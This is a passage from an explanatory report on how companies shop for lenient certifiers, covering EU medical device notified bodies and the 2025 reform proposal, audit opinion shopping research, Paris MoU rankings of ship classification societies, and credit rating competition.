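Manufacturers of older devices had even less freedom to leave their notified body. They may keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk, but only if they applied for a new certificate and signed a contract with a notified body by set deadlines. A manufacturer that ended this contract after the deadlines could have lost the right to sell. Team-NB's *MDR Application and appropriate surveillance Transfer agreement* (2025) is a template for moving such an application safely. It works only if the new contract starts when the old one ends, so the manufacturer needs to find a second notified body willing to take the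 application before leaving the first.

Nobody has measured shopping under either law, so none of this proves that it became rare. A shortage is also a poor way to protect patients, because it delays good devices as well as bad ones. The Commission found that manufacturers were withdrawing products for small groups of patients because of the cost and effort of compliance. Notified bodies still seem to differ in strictness. More manufacturers and other companies disagreed than agreed that assessments had become more uniform than under the old directives. Companies that dislike the new rules had a reason to complain, but national authorities still supervise notified bodies in different ways.

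That protection is weakening. The Commission reports that people in the industry no longer see capacity as a main problem for medical devices, and another 12 organisations were applying for designation in October 2025. Manufacturers of some complex products, such as active implants, still have less choice because fewer notified bodies can assess them.

### The December 2025 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is meant to make certification cheaper and more predictable. The Commission estimates that it would save more than €3 billion a year. Its summary mentions no changes to Articles 53, 57 or 58, which contain the rules on refusals, the database and transfers. However, several other changes would affect how easy or profitable it is to shop among notified bodies.

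The proposal would give notified bodies and manufacturers a legal basis for "structured dialogue" before and after an application. Manufacturers have a reasonable case for this. In a survey of notified bodies, 71% said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate, and talking early might prevent some of these problems. But it may save little time, since about three quarters of the notified bodies already using structured dialogue estimated that it shortened assessments by less than 25% or not at all.

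The dialogue could make shopping easier by working like a preliminary rating. A manufacturer could hold one with several notified bodies and apply to the most encouraging. Documented procedures would make these talks easier to inspect than a phone call, but the Commission's summary doesn't mention any duty to report them to other notified bodies. EU rating agencies, by contrast, have to list the issuers that received preliminary ratings.

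Notified bodies would also have to reduce their fees for small and very small manufacturers, and for devices for small groups of patients. This would make a second application cheaper, but probably not by enough to matter. Manufacturers put the average full cost of a first product certificate at about €617,000, including staff and clinical data, while notified bodies reported average fees of about €76,000.

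A separate power for the Commission to set the level and structure of all fees could matter more. The Commission could use it to ban fees that depend on the result, like the one the undercover reporters were offered. But if all notified bodies had to charge the same fees, they could compete for clients only on other things, such as speed, service and leniency.

Lighter surveillance would make a lenient certificate more valuable to a manufacturer. Certificates now last at most five years before the notified body must reassess the device. Under the proposal, most would have no expiry date, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. They could replace visits with remote audits, and audit a manufacturer only every two years if there were no safety issues. Unannounced audits would need a specific cause. A manufacturer that got a weak device past one notified body would face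 fewer later checks, and the notified body's mistake would be less likely to be exposed. The restriction on unannounced audits is the most worrying change, because a manufacturer that successfully hides a problem gives no cause for a visit.

On the other hand, removing the expiry date would end renewals, at which a notified body that wants to keep a client has a reason to be generous.

The proposal would also reduce notified bodies' income, which might make them keener to win clients. On average, they charge about €49,000 for a recent quality system certificate and €23,000 a year to maintain it, or about €166,000 over five years. If less frequent audits halved the maintenance fees, the five-year total would fall to about €108,000.

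Two other changes should make leniency riskier or shopping less attractive. Joint teams, with experts from the Commission and other countries, would help to monitor each notified body at least every two years. This would replace a full reassessment every five years. National authorities now monitor notified bodies without direct central oversight. The 2013 inspections suggest that outsiders can find faults that a country's own authority has tolerated, so joint monitoring could reduce catering more than the rules on refusals would.

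A manufacturer could also take a dispute with its notified body to the national authority responsible for that body. If A had wrongly refused the knee implant, the company could get the decision reviewed without looking for a more lenient assessor. But a manufacturer will only complain that its notified body was too strict. Patients don't take part in the assessment and can't complain that it was too lenient, so the procedure may push notified bodies towards approval.

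Notified bodies have objected to the reduction in checks. On 3 December 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that reducing independent assessments or exempting medical devices from parts of the EU AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and would lose work under the proposal, so they have a commercial reason to object. But they are right that some problems are found only if somebody looks for them.

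The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform the same day, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Parliament and member state governments still have to agree on a final text, so the 2017 rules on refusals, audits and five-year certificates remain in force for now.

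## Opinion shopping in financial statement audits

An auditor with doubts about a company's accounts usually still gives an opinion but adds a warning or reservation, whereas a notified body can refuse a certificate. A listed company needs a new opinion every year, so it can often tell from past audits how strict its auditor is.

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" some part that breaks accounting rules or that it could not check properly. In a going-concern opinion, the auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of larger US listed companies have also given an opinion on internal control, meaning the company's procedures for getting its figures right. A material weakness is a fault in these procedures that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.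 If one exists at the end of the year, the opinion on internal control must be unfavourable. The auditor reports less serious faults only to management and the audit committee, so a company has much to gain if the auditor classifies a fault as less serious.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, classified 19,273 US audit opinions from 1996 to 1998. About 6% were going-concern warnings, and only 11 were qualified. Both kinds of opinion tend to lower a company's share price and make it harder to raise money.

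A company that expects an unfavourable opinion can dismiss its auditor or threaten to. If the threat works, the auditor keeps the client and issues a clean opinion that looks like any other, so researchers have mostly studied dismissals.

### Why counting switches misleads

Early US studies found that companies tended to change auditors after an unfavourable opinion, but that the new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones. Some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

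These studies compared the new auditor's opinion with the previous year's, but the relevant comparison is with the opinion the old auditor would have given this year. Suppose a company had a clean opinion last year, but its sales have since collapsed. There is a 60% chance that its present auditor would give a going-concern warning, and a 40% chance that a new one would. The company changes auditors and gets a warning anyway. A before-and-after comparison shows a clean opinion followed by a bad one, although changing auditors cut the risk of a warning by a third.

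### Estimating the opinion a company did not get

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated these missing opinions for UK companies. He later applied the same method to the US opinions, which included 18,445 cases where a company kept its auditor and 828 where a company dismissed its auditor.

He first estimated how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether it had changed auditors. The model gives each company a score:

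score = a + bM + cX + D(d + eM + fX)

M is 1 if last year's opinion was unfavourable, X stands for measures such as profit, debt and size, and D is 1 if the company changed auditors. A higher score means a higher probability of an unfavourable opinion. The terms in brackets allow for differences in how new and existing auditors judge companies.

Lennox then calculated two probabilities for every company, P_old with D set to 0 and P_new with D set to 1, which gave him one for the choice the company made and one for the choice it rejected. He tested whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor the more P_old exceeded P_new. A company that would face a 30% risk with its present auditor and 20% with a new one has a reason to leave. If the figures are reversed, it has a reason to stay, and staying for that reason also counts as shopping.

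The UK companies in his study, which covered 1988 to 1994, did behave this way. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) summarises his finding that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices.

The US results were similar. Lennox's estimates imply that if a company had received an unfavourable opinion the previous year and had a 50% chance of another from the same auditor, switching auditors would reduce that chance to about 25%. For a company with a clean record, switching slightly increased the risk of an unfavourable opinion, for example from 5% to 7%.

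He classed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping because P_old was higher than P_new. These dismissals lowered the predicted risk of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points on average, while the other 686 raised it by 1.7 points. Across all 828, the predicted risk fell by less than 2 points on average, which helps explain why earlier researchers missed the opinion shopping.

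The 17% is a rough figure. It includes any dismissal that lowered the predicted risk, even if the company only wanted a cheaper audit, and it leaves out threats of dismissal. The method also estimates P_new from companies that changed auditors. If some of them left because they knew their business was recovering, their new auditors will look more lenient than they are, because the companies had become safer.

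Companies may also dismiss their auditors out of resentment after a bad opinion. The model predicts that these same companies would gain by leaving, and Lennox's other controls are financial measures, which may not separate resentment from opinion shopping. The timing of the dismissals suggests otherwise, however. A resentful company would probably leave soon after the bad opinion, but the dismissals classed as shopping came on average 49 days before the end of the next financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. By then a company has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and a new auditor has less time to find problems.

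### Internal control opinions and local competition

Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied the method to internal control opinions. Outsiders can often see that a company is close to bankruptcy, but they have few ways other than the auditor's opinion to learn that its controls are weak. A company may therefore gain more by avoiding an unfavourable opinion on its controls than by avoiding a bankruptcy warning. The main sample contained 11,361 yearly observations from 2005 to 2011 on companies that began the year with a Big 4 audit firm. The company received an unfavourable internal control opinion in about 4% of these observations and dismissed its auditor in 322.

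Companies again tended to make the choice that lowered their risk of an unfavourable opinion. The evidence was weaker when Newton and colleagues excluded companies that had switched to non-Big 4 auditors, so some of the leniency may have come from smaller auditors.

They also measured competition in each metropolitan area, for example by the gap in market share between a company's auditor and its closest local rival. Using their main measure, they found shopping only in the more competitive half of the markets. Using a second version, they found it in both halves, but the overall pattern was still stronger where competition was greater. This fits the model of Camanho and colleagues, in which each client uses one certifier and a rival usually makes certifiers more lenient. But a company in a competitive market also has more auditors to choose from, so it may find one that honestly disagrees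 with its present auditor.

Dismissals in the second half of the financial year showed the clearest signs of shopping. On the main measure, Newton and colleagues found shopping in all nine versions of their test for late dismissals and in none of the nine for early ones. However, there were only 85 late dismissals.

The number of material weaknesses reported in the United States fell from 629 in the first year after Sarbanes-Oxley to 141 in 2011. Newton and colleagues found that opinion shopping was no stronger in 2008–2011 than in 2005–2007, so an increase in shopping is unlikely to explain the fall. Companies had probably improved their controls, though poor auditing may also have contributed. In 15% of the audits that the US audit regulator inspected over three years, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on internal controls.

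### A different view or a more compliant auditor

A company may change auditors because its current one is too strict and another would honestly reach a different opinion, or because it wants one that will give in to pressure. Lennox's method cannot distinguish these motives, so Choi and colleagues looked at what happened after companies switched. Their sample contained 30,333 yearly observations on US companies from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 changes of auditor.

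Companies that switched auditors to get a better opinion later had to correct their published accounts more often than other companies, including those that switched for other reasons. They also relied more on accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment, and their new auditors charged higher fees. Choi and colleagues conclude that these auditors were less independent, though an auditor might also charge more because it considers a client risky.

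*Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* (Choi et al.) found that auditors more often failed to warn of trouble at distressed companies that had changed auditors to avoid a warning. Companies that kept a lenient auditor for the same purpose did not show this effect. Some of the missed warnings may have been honest mistakes, because a new auditor knows less about the company. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) found that changing auditors in itself made UK audit reports less accurate. But this cannot fully explain the results of Choi et al., because they also compared opinion shoppers with other companies that had new auditors.

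Some shopping looks harmless. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Successful shoppers tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and to choose offices that gave few false warnings. Their later accounts were also more reliable than those of companies whose attempts failed, so the successful shoppers may well have been escaping a mistaken opinion.

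Recent research suggests that companies also shop for favourable treatment of particular figures in their accounts. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025), a study of Korean audits, cites work from the same year by DeFond and colleagues, which found that managers may dismiss auditors to get estimates that increase reported profit, such as a lower estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. After these dismissals, there were more corrections to published accounts and more questions from the SEC. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* (2025) found that US companies with aggressive accounting were more likely to change auditors when they received favourable opinions. Studies that look only for an improved opinion may therefore miss a lot of shopping.

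Investors and lenders seem to allow for some of this. The Korean study cites evidence that share prices respond less to the profits reported by companies suspected of opinion shopping, and that these companies pay more to borrow.

### Changing the partner instead of the firm

A company can also press its audit firm to replace the partner in charge of its audit. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) tested this in China, where the public can see which partners worked on an audit. Using Lennox's method, they found that companies obtained more favorable opinions by changing partners.

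Opinion shopping was more likely to work for clients that were important to the audit firm's income. It was less likely to work if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, possibly because partners resist more when their own money is at risk. Chen and colleagues also compared the partners' records. Where a company's opinion had improved after a change of partner, the new partner was generally more likely to give clean opinions than the old one. These records are more direct evidence of a difference in strictness than a prediction based on a company's finances.

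The result may not hold elsewhere. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that Spanish companies successfully shopped for audit opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing audit partners.

In the United States, audit partners have reason to fear giving an unfavourable opinion even if the client stays with the firm. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* describes a study which found that partners who gave unfavourable internal control opinions were more likely to be moved to other clients. They also tended to get less prestigious work and lower fees. The effects appeared stronger when the client was economically important.

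### US safeguards when a company changes auditors

A US listed company that changes auditors must promptly file a public notice, whereas a bond issuer that rejects an agency's preliminary rating has no such change to report because it never hired the agency. In the notice, the company must disclose any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions in the previous two years, and state whether the audit committee recommended or approved the change. The old auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file that letter too.

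The notice must also disclose certain consultations with the new auditor before its appointment, including advice on what opinion it might give. This requirement resembles the EU's lists of preliminary ratings, but it doesn't cover auditors that the company consulted but did not hire.

Auditing standards require a new auditor to ask the client for permission to question the previous auditor on matters including disagreements and the reasons for the change. When another firm's client asks an auditor for a second opinion, the auditor is also expected to consult the client's current auditor. This makes it harder for companies to sound out auditors secretly than to sound out notified bodies.

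Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when companies disclosed a disagreement with a departing auditor. Public notice also lets outsiders question a change of auditor. Choi and colleagues report that investors suspected opinion shopping after the online retailer Overstock.com replaced PwC with Grant Thornton in 2009 and moved to KPMG shortly afterwards.

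But Lennox found that companies shopped successfully for audit opinions in the United States as well as in Britain, where they did not have to notify the stock exchange when they changed auditors. A company can leave before a difference of opinion becomes a formal disagreement, and the notice may reveal little about its motives. Only 163 of the 828 US companies that dismissed their auditors gave a reason, most often lower fees. Companies don't have to give this notice when only the partner within their audit firm changes.

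The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, can object before the company changes auditors. In Lennox's US sample, committees approved 38% of the dismissals he classed as shopping and 65% of the others. He concluded that committees had objected to some of the shopping dismissals. The lower approval rate could also mean that committees were involved less often, but committees that took part tended to hold extra meetings, and he found no sign of fewer meetings when a company was shopping.

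The companies dismissed their auditors anyway, and independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Lennox could not count the dismissals that committees prevented, because companies didn't disclose the committee's role when they kept their auditor.

Sarbanes-Oxley made audit committees directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing auditors, and required all their members to be independent. Newton and colleagues found shopping to avoid going-concern opinions before the Act but not after it. But only 91 of their post-Act observations involved a company with a going-concern opinion the year before, so they may have had too few cases to detect it. Choi and colleagues did find such shopping after the Act, in a much larger sample. They suggest that managers might still influence the choice of auditor by getting sympathetic directors onto the committee.

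### Limits on changing auditors in Korea

Korea restricted the choice of auditor more directly. From 2000, companies on its main stock exchange had to keep an auditor for three years at a time, and from 2006 they also had to change auditors after six years. The rule requiring a change was unpopular, and lawmakers voted in 2009 to repeal it.

*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* uses a version of Lennox's method to estimate whether each company would have preferred to keep or change its auditor if free to choose. Companies that had to keep an auditor they would have kept anyway were more likely to get clean opinions, and their accounts contained more irregularities. They were also more likely to rehire the auditor when the obligation ended. Companies that had to leave an auditor they would have left anyway gained no similar advantage.

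The study classes both groups as disguised opinion shoppers, but this stretches the term, since the law had made the decision for them that year. It also cites 2024 research by Lee and colleagues that compared the rules as a whole and found that compulsory retention reduced opinion shopping while compulsory rotation increased it. Both findings could be right, because compulsory retention stops a company from leaving a strict auditor but also protects its relationship with a lenient one.

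## Measuring how strict competing certifiers are

A regulator can't identify lenient certifiers from pass rates alone, because the quality of their clients' products may differ. Suppose certifiers A and B each have 100 clients. Ninety of A's clients have sound products, but only 75 of B's do. If both certifiers test perfectly, A passes 90% and B passes 75%, so A looks more lenient even though the two are equally strict.

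Shopping makes pass rates even more misleading, because companies with bad products look for lenient certifiers. Suppose certifier C passes every sound product and half of the bad ones, and its reputation has attracted 60 sound products and 40 bad ones. It passes 80%, so it looks stricter than A, which makes no mistakes. Comparing pass rates would be fair if certifiers received their clients at random. Researchers can compare the harshness of criminal judges this way, because some courts assign cases randomly. When clients choose their certifier, we need another way to separate its strictness from the quality of its clients.

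### Comparing opinions and later failures

The simplest way is to compare two certifiers' opinions of the same products. Suppose A and B both assess 200 products. They agree on passing 150 and failing 20, A alone passes 24, and B alone passes 6. The 170 agreements don't show which certifier is stricter. If the two were equally strict, the 30 disagreements should split about evenly, and the chance that A alone would pass 24 or more of those products would be less than one in a thousand.

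Comparing certifiers' opinions of the same products requires many products with two independent opinions, which are common for bonds but rare for devices and audits. The client may also decide which certifiers give an opinion. Baghai and Becker, for example, could not compare S&P with an agency that a bank had dropped. Agreement can also be misleading, since S&P and Moody's reached similar CDO ratings partly by adjusting towards each other. When two certifiers disagree, the comparison doesn't show whether one is too lenient or the other too strict.

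Later failures can help settle that, but client mix distorts this comparison too. In the opening example, suppose that A and B each pass one bad product in five. A passes 2 of its 10 bad products, so 2.2% of the 92 products it approves are bad. B passes 5 of its 25, so 6.3% of the 80 it approves are bad. B's approved products are almost three times as likely to be bad, although both certifiers catch the same share of bad products.

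The problem is smaller for bonds, because bonds with the same grade should carry similar risk. If one agency's BBB bonds default more often than another's, its standard for BBB is probably lower. A pass/fail certificate, by contrast, covers everything from excellent products to barely acceptable ones. Comparing failures also requires consistent reporting, and some EU countries used to send almost no warnings about faulty devices.

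### Predictions, planted faults, retests and file reviews

Lennox's method of predicting the opinion a company would have received from another auditor can also be adapted to compare certifiers. Suppose certifiers A and B each have 100 clients, and a model of past decisions predicts 12 refusals by A and 24 by B. If A refuses 6 and B refuses 24, A looks lenient even after we allow for its better clients. But A may know something good about its clients that the model leaves out. And if every certifier has relaxed its standards, those relaxed standards become the model's baseline. Ashcraft and colleagues avoided this second problem by predicting mortgage defaults instead of ratings.

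Testers can remove the effect of client mix by submitting products they know to be bad, as reporters did with the invented hip implant. Suppose they send each of two certifiers 20 applications with the same dangerous fault, and A catches 18 while B catches 14. Two equally careful certifiers would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in four. Convincing fakes are expensive, so samples will usually be small. A fictitious company also can't offer years of future business, so the test may miss favours that a certifier does only for its largest clients.

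A regulator can instead retest a random sample of approved products, as researchers did with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. If 8 out of 100 fail, the true share of bad products among those approved is probably between 4% and 15%. This avoids waiting for accidents, but a certifier with worse clients will still tend to have a higher failure rate. Retesting refused products as well solves this. In the example of later failures, it would show that A refused 8 of its 10 bad products and B refused 20 of its 25, or 80% in both cases. But retesting requires a quick and reliable test, and there isn't one for whether a hip implant will last fifteen years.

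For such products, regulators or other certifiers can review the certifiers' files. Suppose they take 30 approvals at random from each certifier and decide that the evidence was too weak in 3 of A's and 9 of B's. Such reviews can reveal poor work before anyone is hurt. But a certifier can write a convincing file for a bad decision. Inspectors also often choose the riskiest files, which makes certifiers with difficult clients look worse. Certifiers that review each other may go easy on a rival that will soon review them.

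### How port inspectors rank ship certifiers

Shipping has a public ranking of certifiers based on inspections by outsiders. These certifiers, called classification societies, are private organisations that survey ships and, if a ship's flag country authorises them, issue safety certificates on that country's behalf. Shipowners pay the society and usually choose it from a list that the flag country has approved. Panama's list has 29 names, according to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Merchant Marine Circular MMC-136* (2026).

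Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious faults. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025. The inspectors work for neither the shipowner nor the ship's classification society.

Under the Paris MoU's *Criteria for Responsibility Assessment of Recognised Organisations (ROs)*, a detention counts against the society only if the fault concerns a certificate that the society issued or endorsed and the society carried out the last survey. Serious corrosion or cracking in the hull counts unless it clearly developed after that survey. Faulty equipment counts if the survey took place less than 90 days earlier, or if the fault would clearly have existed at the time. Accidental damage and probable theft don't count.

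The Paris MoU then compares the detentions attributed to each society over three years with two limits:

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, p is a fixed benchmark of 2%, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence. A society gets a "low" performance rating if its detentions exceed the upper limit, "high" if they are below the lower limit, and "medium" if they are in between. A society with no detentions can also get "high", even if it has had few inspections.

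The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 273 inspections, so Np is 5.46 and the square root is 2.31. Its upper limit is 5.46 + 0.5 + 1.645 × 2.31, or about 9.8. It had 11 detentions, so it rates "low", but nine would have made it "medium".

The Paris MoU (2026) list for July 2026 to July 2027 rates 11 societies high and 18 medium. The low group consists of two named societies and a residual category called "Other". These are some of the results for 2023–2025:

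| Society | Inspections | Attributed detentions | Rate | Lower and upper limits | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 107 and 144 | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 335 and 399 | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 156 and 200 | High |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 559 | 3 | 0.54% | 5 and 17 | High |
| Intermaritime Certification Services | 78 | 0 | 0% | 0 and 4 | High |
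| Dromon Bureau of Shipping | 640 | 7 | 1.1% | 6 and 19 | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | 5 and 17 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1 and 10 | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | 0 and 5 | Low |
| Other | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | 2 and 12 | Low |

The yardstick is lenient for large societies, because the average detention rate across the full list is about 0.41%. DNV could have had 300 detentions, a rate four times the average, and still been rated "high". Intermaritime's rating is also weak evidence, because a society with a true rate of 2% would have about a one in five chance of no detentions in 78 inspections. The "Other" category accounts for 12% of the attributed detentions but only 0.5% of the inspections, and it doesn't identify the societies responsible.

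A society's rate of missed faults still depends on its mix of clients. Suppose two societies each miss 5% of dangerous ships. If 10% of one society's fleet is dangerous and 40% of the other's, they will miss faults in 0.5% and 2% of their fleets. Ports also differ in how readily they detain ships, so a society's record depends partly on where its clients sail.

### What a poor ranking costs a society

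A society's rating affects how often inspectors board its clients' ships. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* explains that low-risk ships must have an inspection every three years, standard ships every year and high-risk ships every six months. A ship can be low-risk only if its society rates "high", so if the society drops to "medium", its low-risk ships become standard and must be inspected three times as often. Dropping from "medium" to "low" usually matters less, because it adds one point towards the five that make a ship high-risk, and many ships won't be near that total.

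Commercial checks can be harsher. Under *Safety Score 1 and 2*, the rules of the ship-vetting company RightShip, a ship gets the same safety score as one banned from Paris MoU ports if its flag is on the Paris MoU blacklist and its classification society is rated "low". The rules list changing classification society as one remedy.

Regulators can also use the results against the society itself. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 June 2009 on criteria to be followed* (2009) used the Paris formula to help decide whether a society posed an unacceptable threat to safety. A society received six penalty points for a "low" result and three for a "medium" one. The Commission applied the formula separately to data from the Paris MoU, its Asia-Pacific equivalent and the US Coast Guard. A society could receive up to three more points if its detention rate was much higher on ships with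 blacklisted flags than on those with good flags. Panama considers port inspection results in its yearly evaluations. It removed two societies from its list in 2026, but the Panama Maritime Authority gives no reasons for the removals.

A good rating helps to win clients. When the Polish Register of Shipping returned to the top group, it advertised the benefits to shipowners in *PRS in the Elite “High Performance” Group of Paris MoU*. It is harder to establish how many clients a low-ranked society loses. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, which used six years of inspections of 7,500 vessels, found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society. Some of their owners may have wanted fewer inspections, and others an easier survey. Either way, a society that accepts these ships will look worse even if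 its standards haven't changed.

The Paris MoU will replace its formula on 6 July 2027. According to its *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will rate "high" if its detention rate is below average and "low" if the rate is at least twice the average. On the 2023–2025 figures, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai and the Polish Register would fall to "medium", and 16 of the 18 societies rated "medium" under the current formula would have rates in the "low" range. But separate criteria will apply to societies with few inspections.

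The actual results will differ because the Paris MoU is also changing which faults count against a society. Inspectors will link each fault to the relevant certificate, and it will count against the society that issued or endorsed that certificate. They will no longer judge whether the society was responsible. This leaves less to the inspector's discretion but makes it easier to blame a society for poor maintenance after its survey.

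### What the data on notified bodies could show

The published totals for medical devices are too small to support a similar ranking. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports 12,177 certificates and 650 refused applications under the new device regulation by February 2025, so refusals were about 5% of the two combined. As in the Commission's evaluation, most refusals had little to do with safety. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* attributes 65% of them to incomplete applications or devices outside the notified body's scope.

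If that share applies to the 650, about 230 refusals were for other reasons, an average of between four and five for each of the 51 notified bodies surveyed. If all 51 were equally strict and had the same number of clients, about two of them would still reach nine such refusals by chance and look twice as strict as the average.

Refusal rates for each notified body would be more useful than totals. All 53 notified bodies answered a later survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (Gesundheit Österreich, 2026), so the raw data exist. But the public record leaves out withdrawals. Suppose two equally strict notified bodies each find that 10 of 100 devices are unsafe. One refuses all ten, so its refusal rate is 10%. The other warns its clients first and eight withdraw, so it issues two refusals and 90 certificates, and its refusal rate is 2.2%.

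National authorities can see the withdrawals and could correct for them. They could also follow devices from one notified body to another. If B certifies 15 of 20 devices that A refused, while A certifies only 5 of 20 that B refused, A is probably stricter. Tracking devices this way would provide some of the paired opinions that the ban on parallel applications prevents, but the authorities would have to check whether manufacturers had improved the devices between applications.

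For now, the evidence that certifiers differ in strictness is mostly complaints. BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025), written for a group of 35 European medical societies, warns that different notified bodies may reach different results for similar devices. It adds that no public database shows manufacturers what notified bodies have accepted before, and that EU freedom of information law doesn't cover these bodies because they are independent companies. As evidence, it cites manufacturers' statements that unpredictable requirements are one reason to have new devices assessed outside Europe first. These statements don't measure strictness, and two reviewers at the same notified body might disagree as much as reviewers at different ones.

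The BioMed Alliance wants reviewers, regulators and independent experts in each clinical field to agree on common approaches and publish their decisions. This would make strictness easier to measure, but it could also help manufacturers find the most lenient notified body. Device makers who choose a lenient body face no penalty similar to the extra inspections that shipowners risk by choosing a lenient classification society.

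### When disasters are too rare to count

Certification matters most where failures are catastrophic, but such failures are usually too rare to show which certifier is stricter. Suppose a careful notified body's certificates lead to an average of one disaster per 1,000, and a careless one's lead to three. Each has issued 300 certificates, more than most notified bodies have issued under the new regulations. The careless body will have the worse record only about half the time. The two will tie 39% of the time, usually with no disasters, and the careful body will have the worse record 12% of the time.

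Each notified body would need to issue about 7,800 certificates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and about 31 disasters would have happened by then. The 41 notified bodies in the Team-NB survey had issued 13,953 certificates in total by the end of 2025. An implant may also take years to fail, so the record would reflect how carefully the notified bodies worked years earlier, perhaps with different staff.

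Port inspectors judge ship certifiers by counting corroded hulls and broken fire equipment instead of waiting for ships to sink. Hospitals can't inspect a pacemaker's design in the same way, so medical device regulators would have to rely more on planted faults and reviews of randomly chosen files.

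## Whether to have more certifiers, fewer, or assigned ones

A regulator that could measure strictness would still have to decide how many certifiers to license and whether to let companies choose among them. Economists disagree about how a new certifier affects the standards of the existing ones, and there is evidence on both sides. One view, which follows from most of the catering models, is that rivals make certifiers more lenient. The other is that a certifier grows complacent when clients can't avoid it, while a newcomer has to build a reputation by being stricter or more accurate.

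### Rivals that lowered standards

Fitch was a minor agency in the US corporate bond market until it grew through a series of mergers. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences between industries to test whether S&P and Moody's became more generous where Fitch gained most. The test allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

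Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, companies' ratings averaged 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowered the estimate to about one in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The link between ratings and bond yields weakened by about a third.

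Two findings suggest that catering explains the increase. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every US corporate bond whether or not the company pays, so selective disclosure can't easily explain it. The increase was also larger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. Once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn's controls remove only differences that stay constant over time. If an industry becomes safer in ways that company accounts don't show, just as Fitch happens to expand there, honest ratings will rise along with Fitch's share. Becker and Milbourn had looked for signs of this and found that Fitch's growth was not clearly related to an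 industry's borrowing or profits, but such checks can't detect every change in risk. The effect on the level of ratings was modest and is now doubtful. The weaker prediction of defaults is harder to attribute to safer industries, though that finding rests on S&P's ratings alone.

Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. Ratings became stricter after S&P's regional market share grew. An increase of one standard deviation in that share predicted ratings 0.6 notches lower in the United States and 1.3 notches lower elsewhere. They also found that after the SEC recognised a local Japanese agency, JCR, in 2007, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to its ratings of other companies in the region.

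The Japanese case is less clear than it looks. According to HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), JCR's market share had climbed from 25% to about 70% by the time of its recognition, and then fell to 60%. If JCR put more pressure on S&P in 2007, it wasn't by gaining market share. Stricter ratings are also not necessarily better. Hung and colleagues found no rise in default rates that would justify the lower ratings, so S&P may have been too harsh where it was dominant, as agencies seem to have been after the Dodd-Frank Act.

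For government debt, whether competition raises or lowers ratings depends on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after DBRS did.

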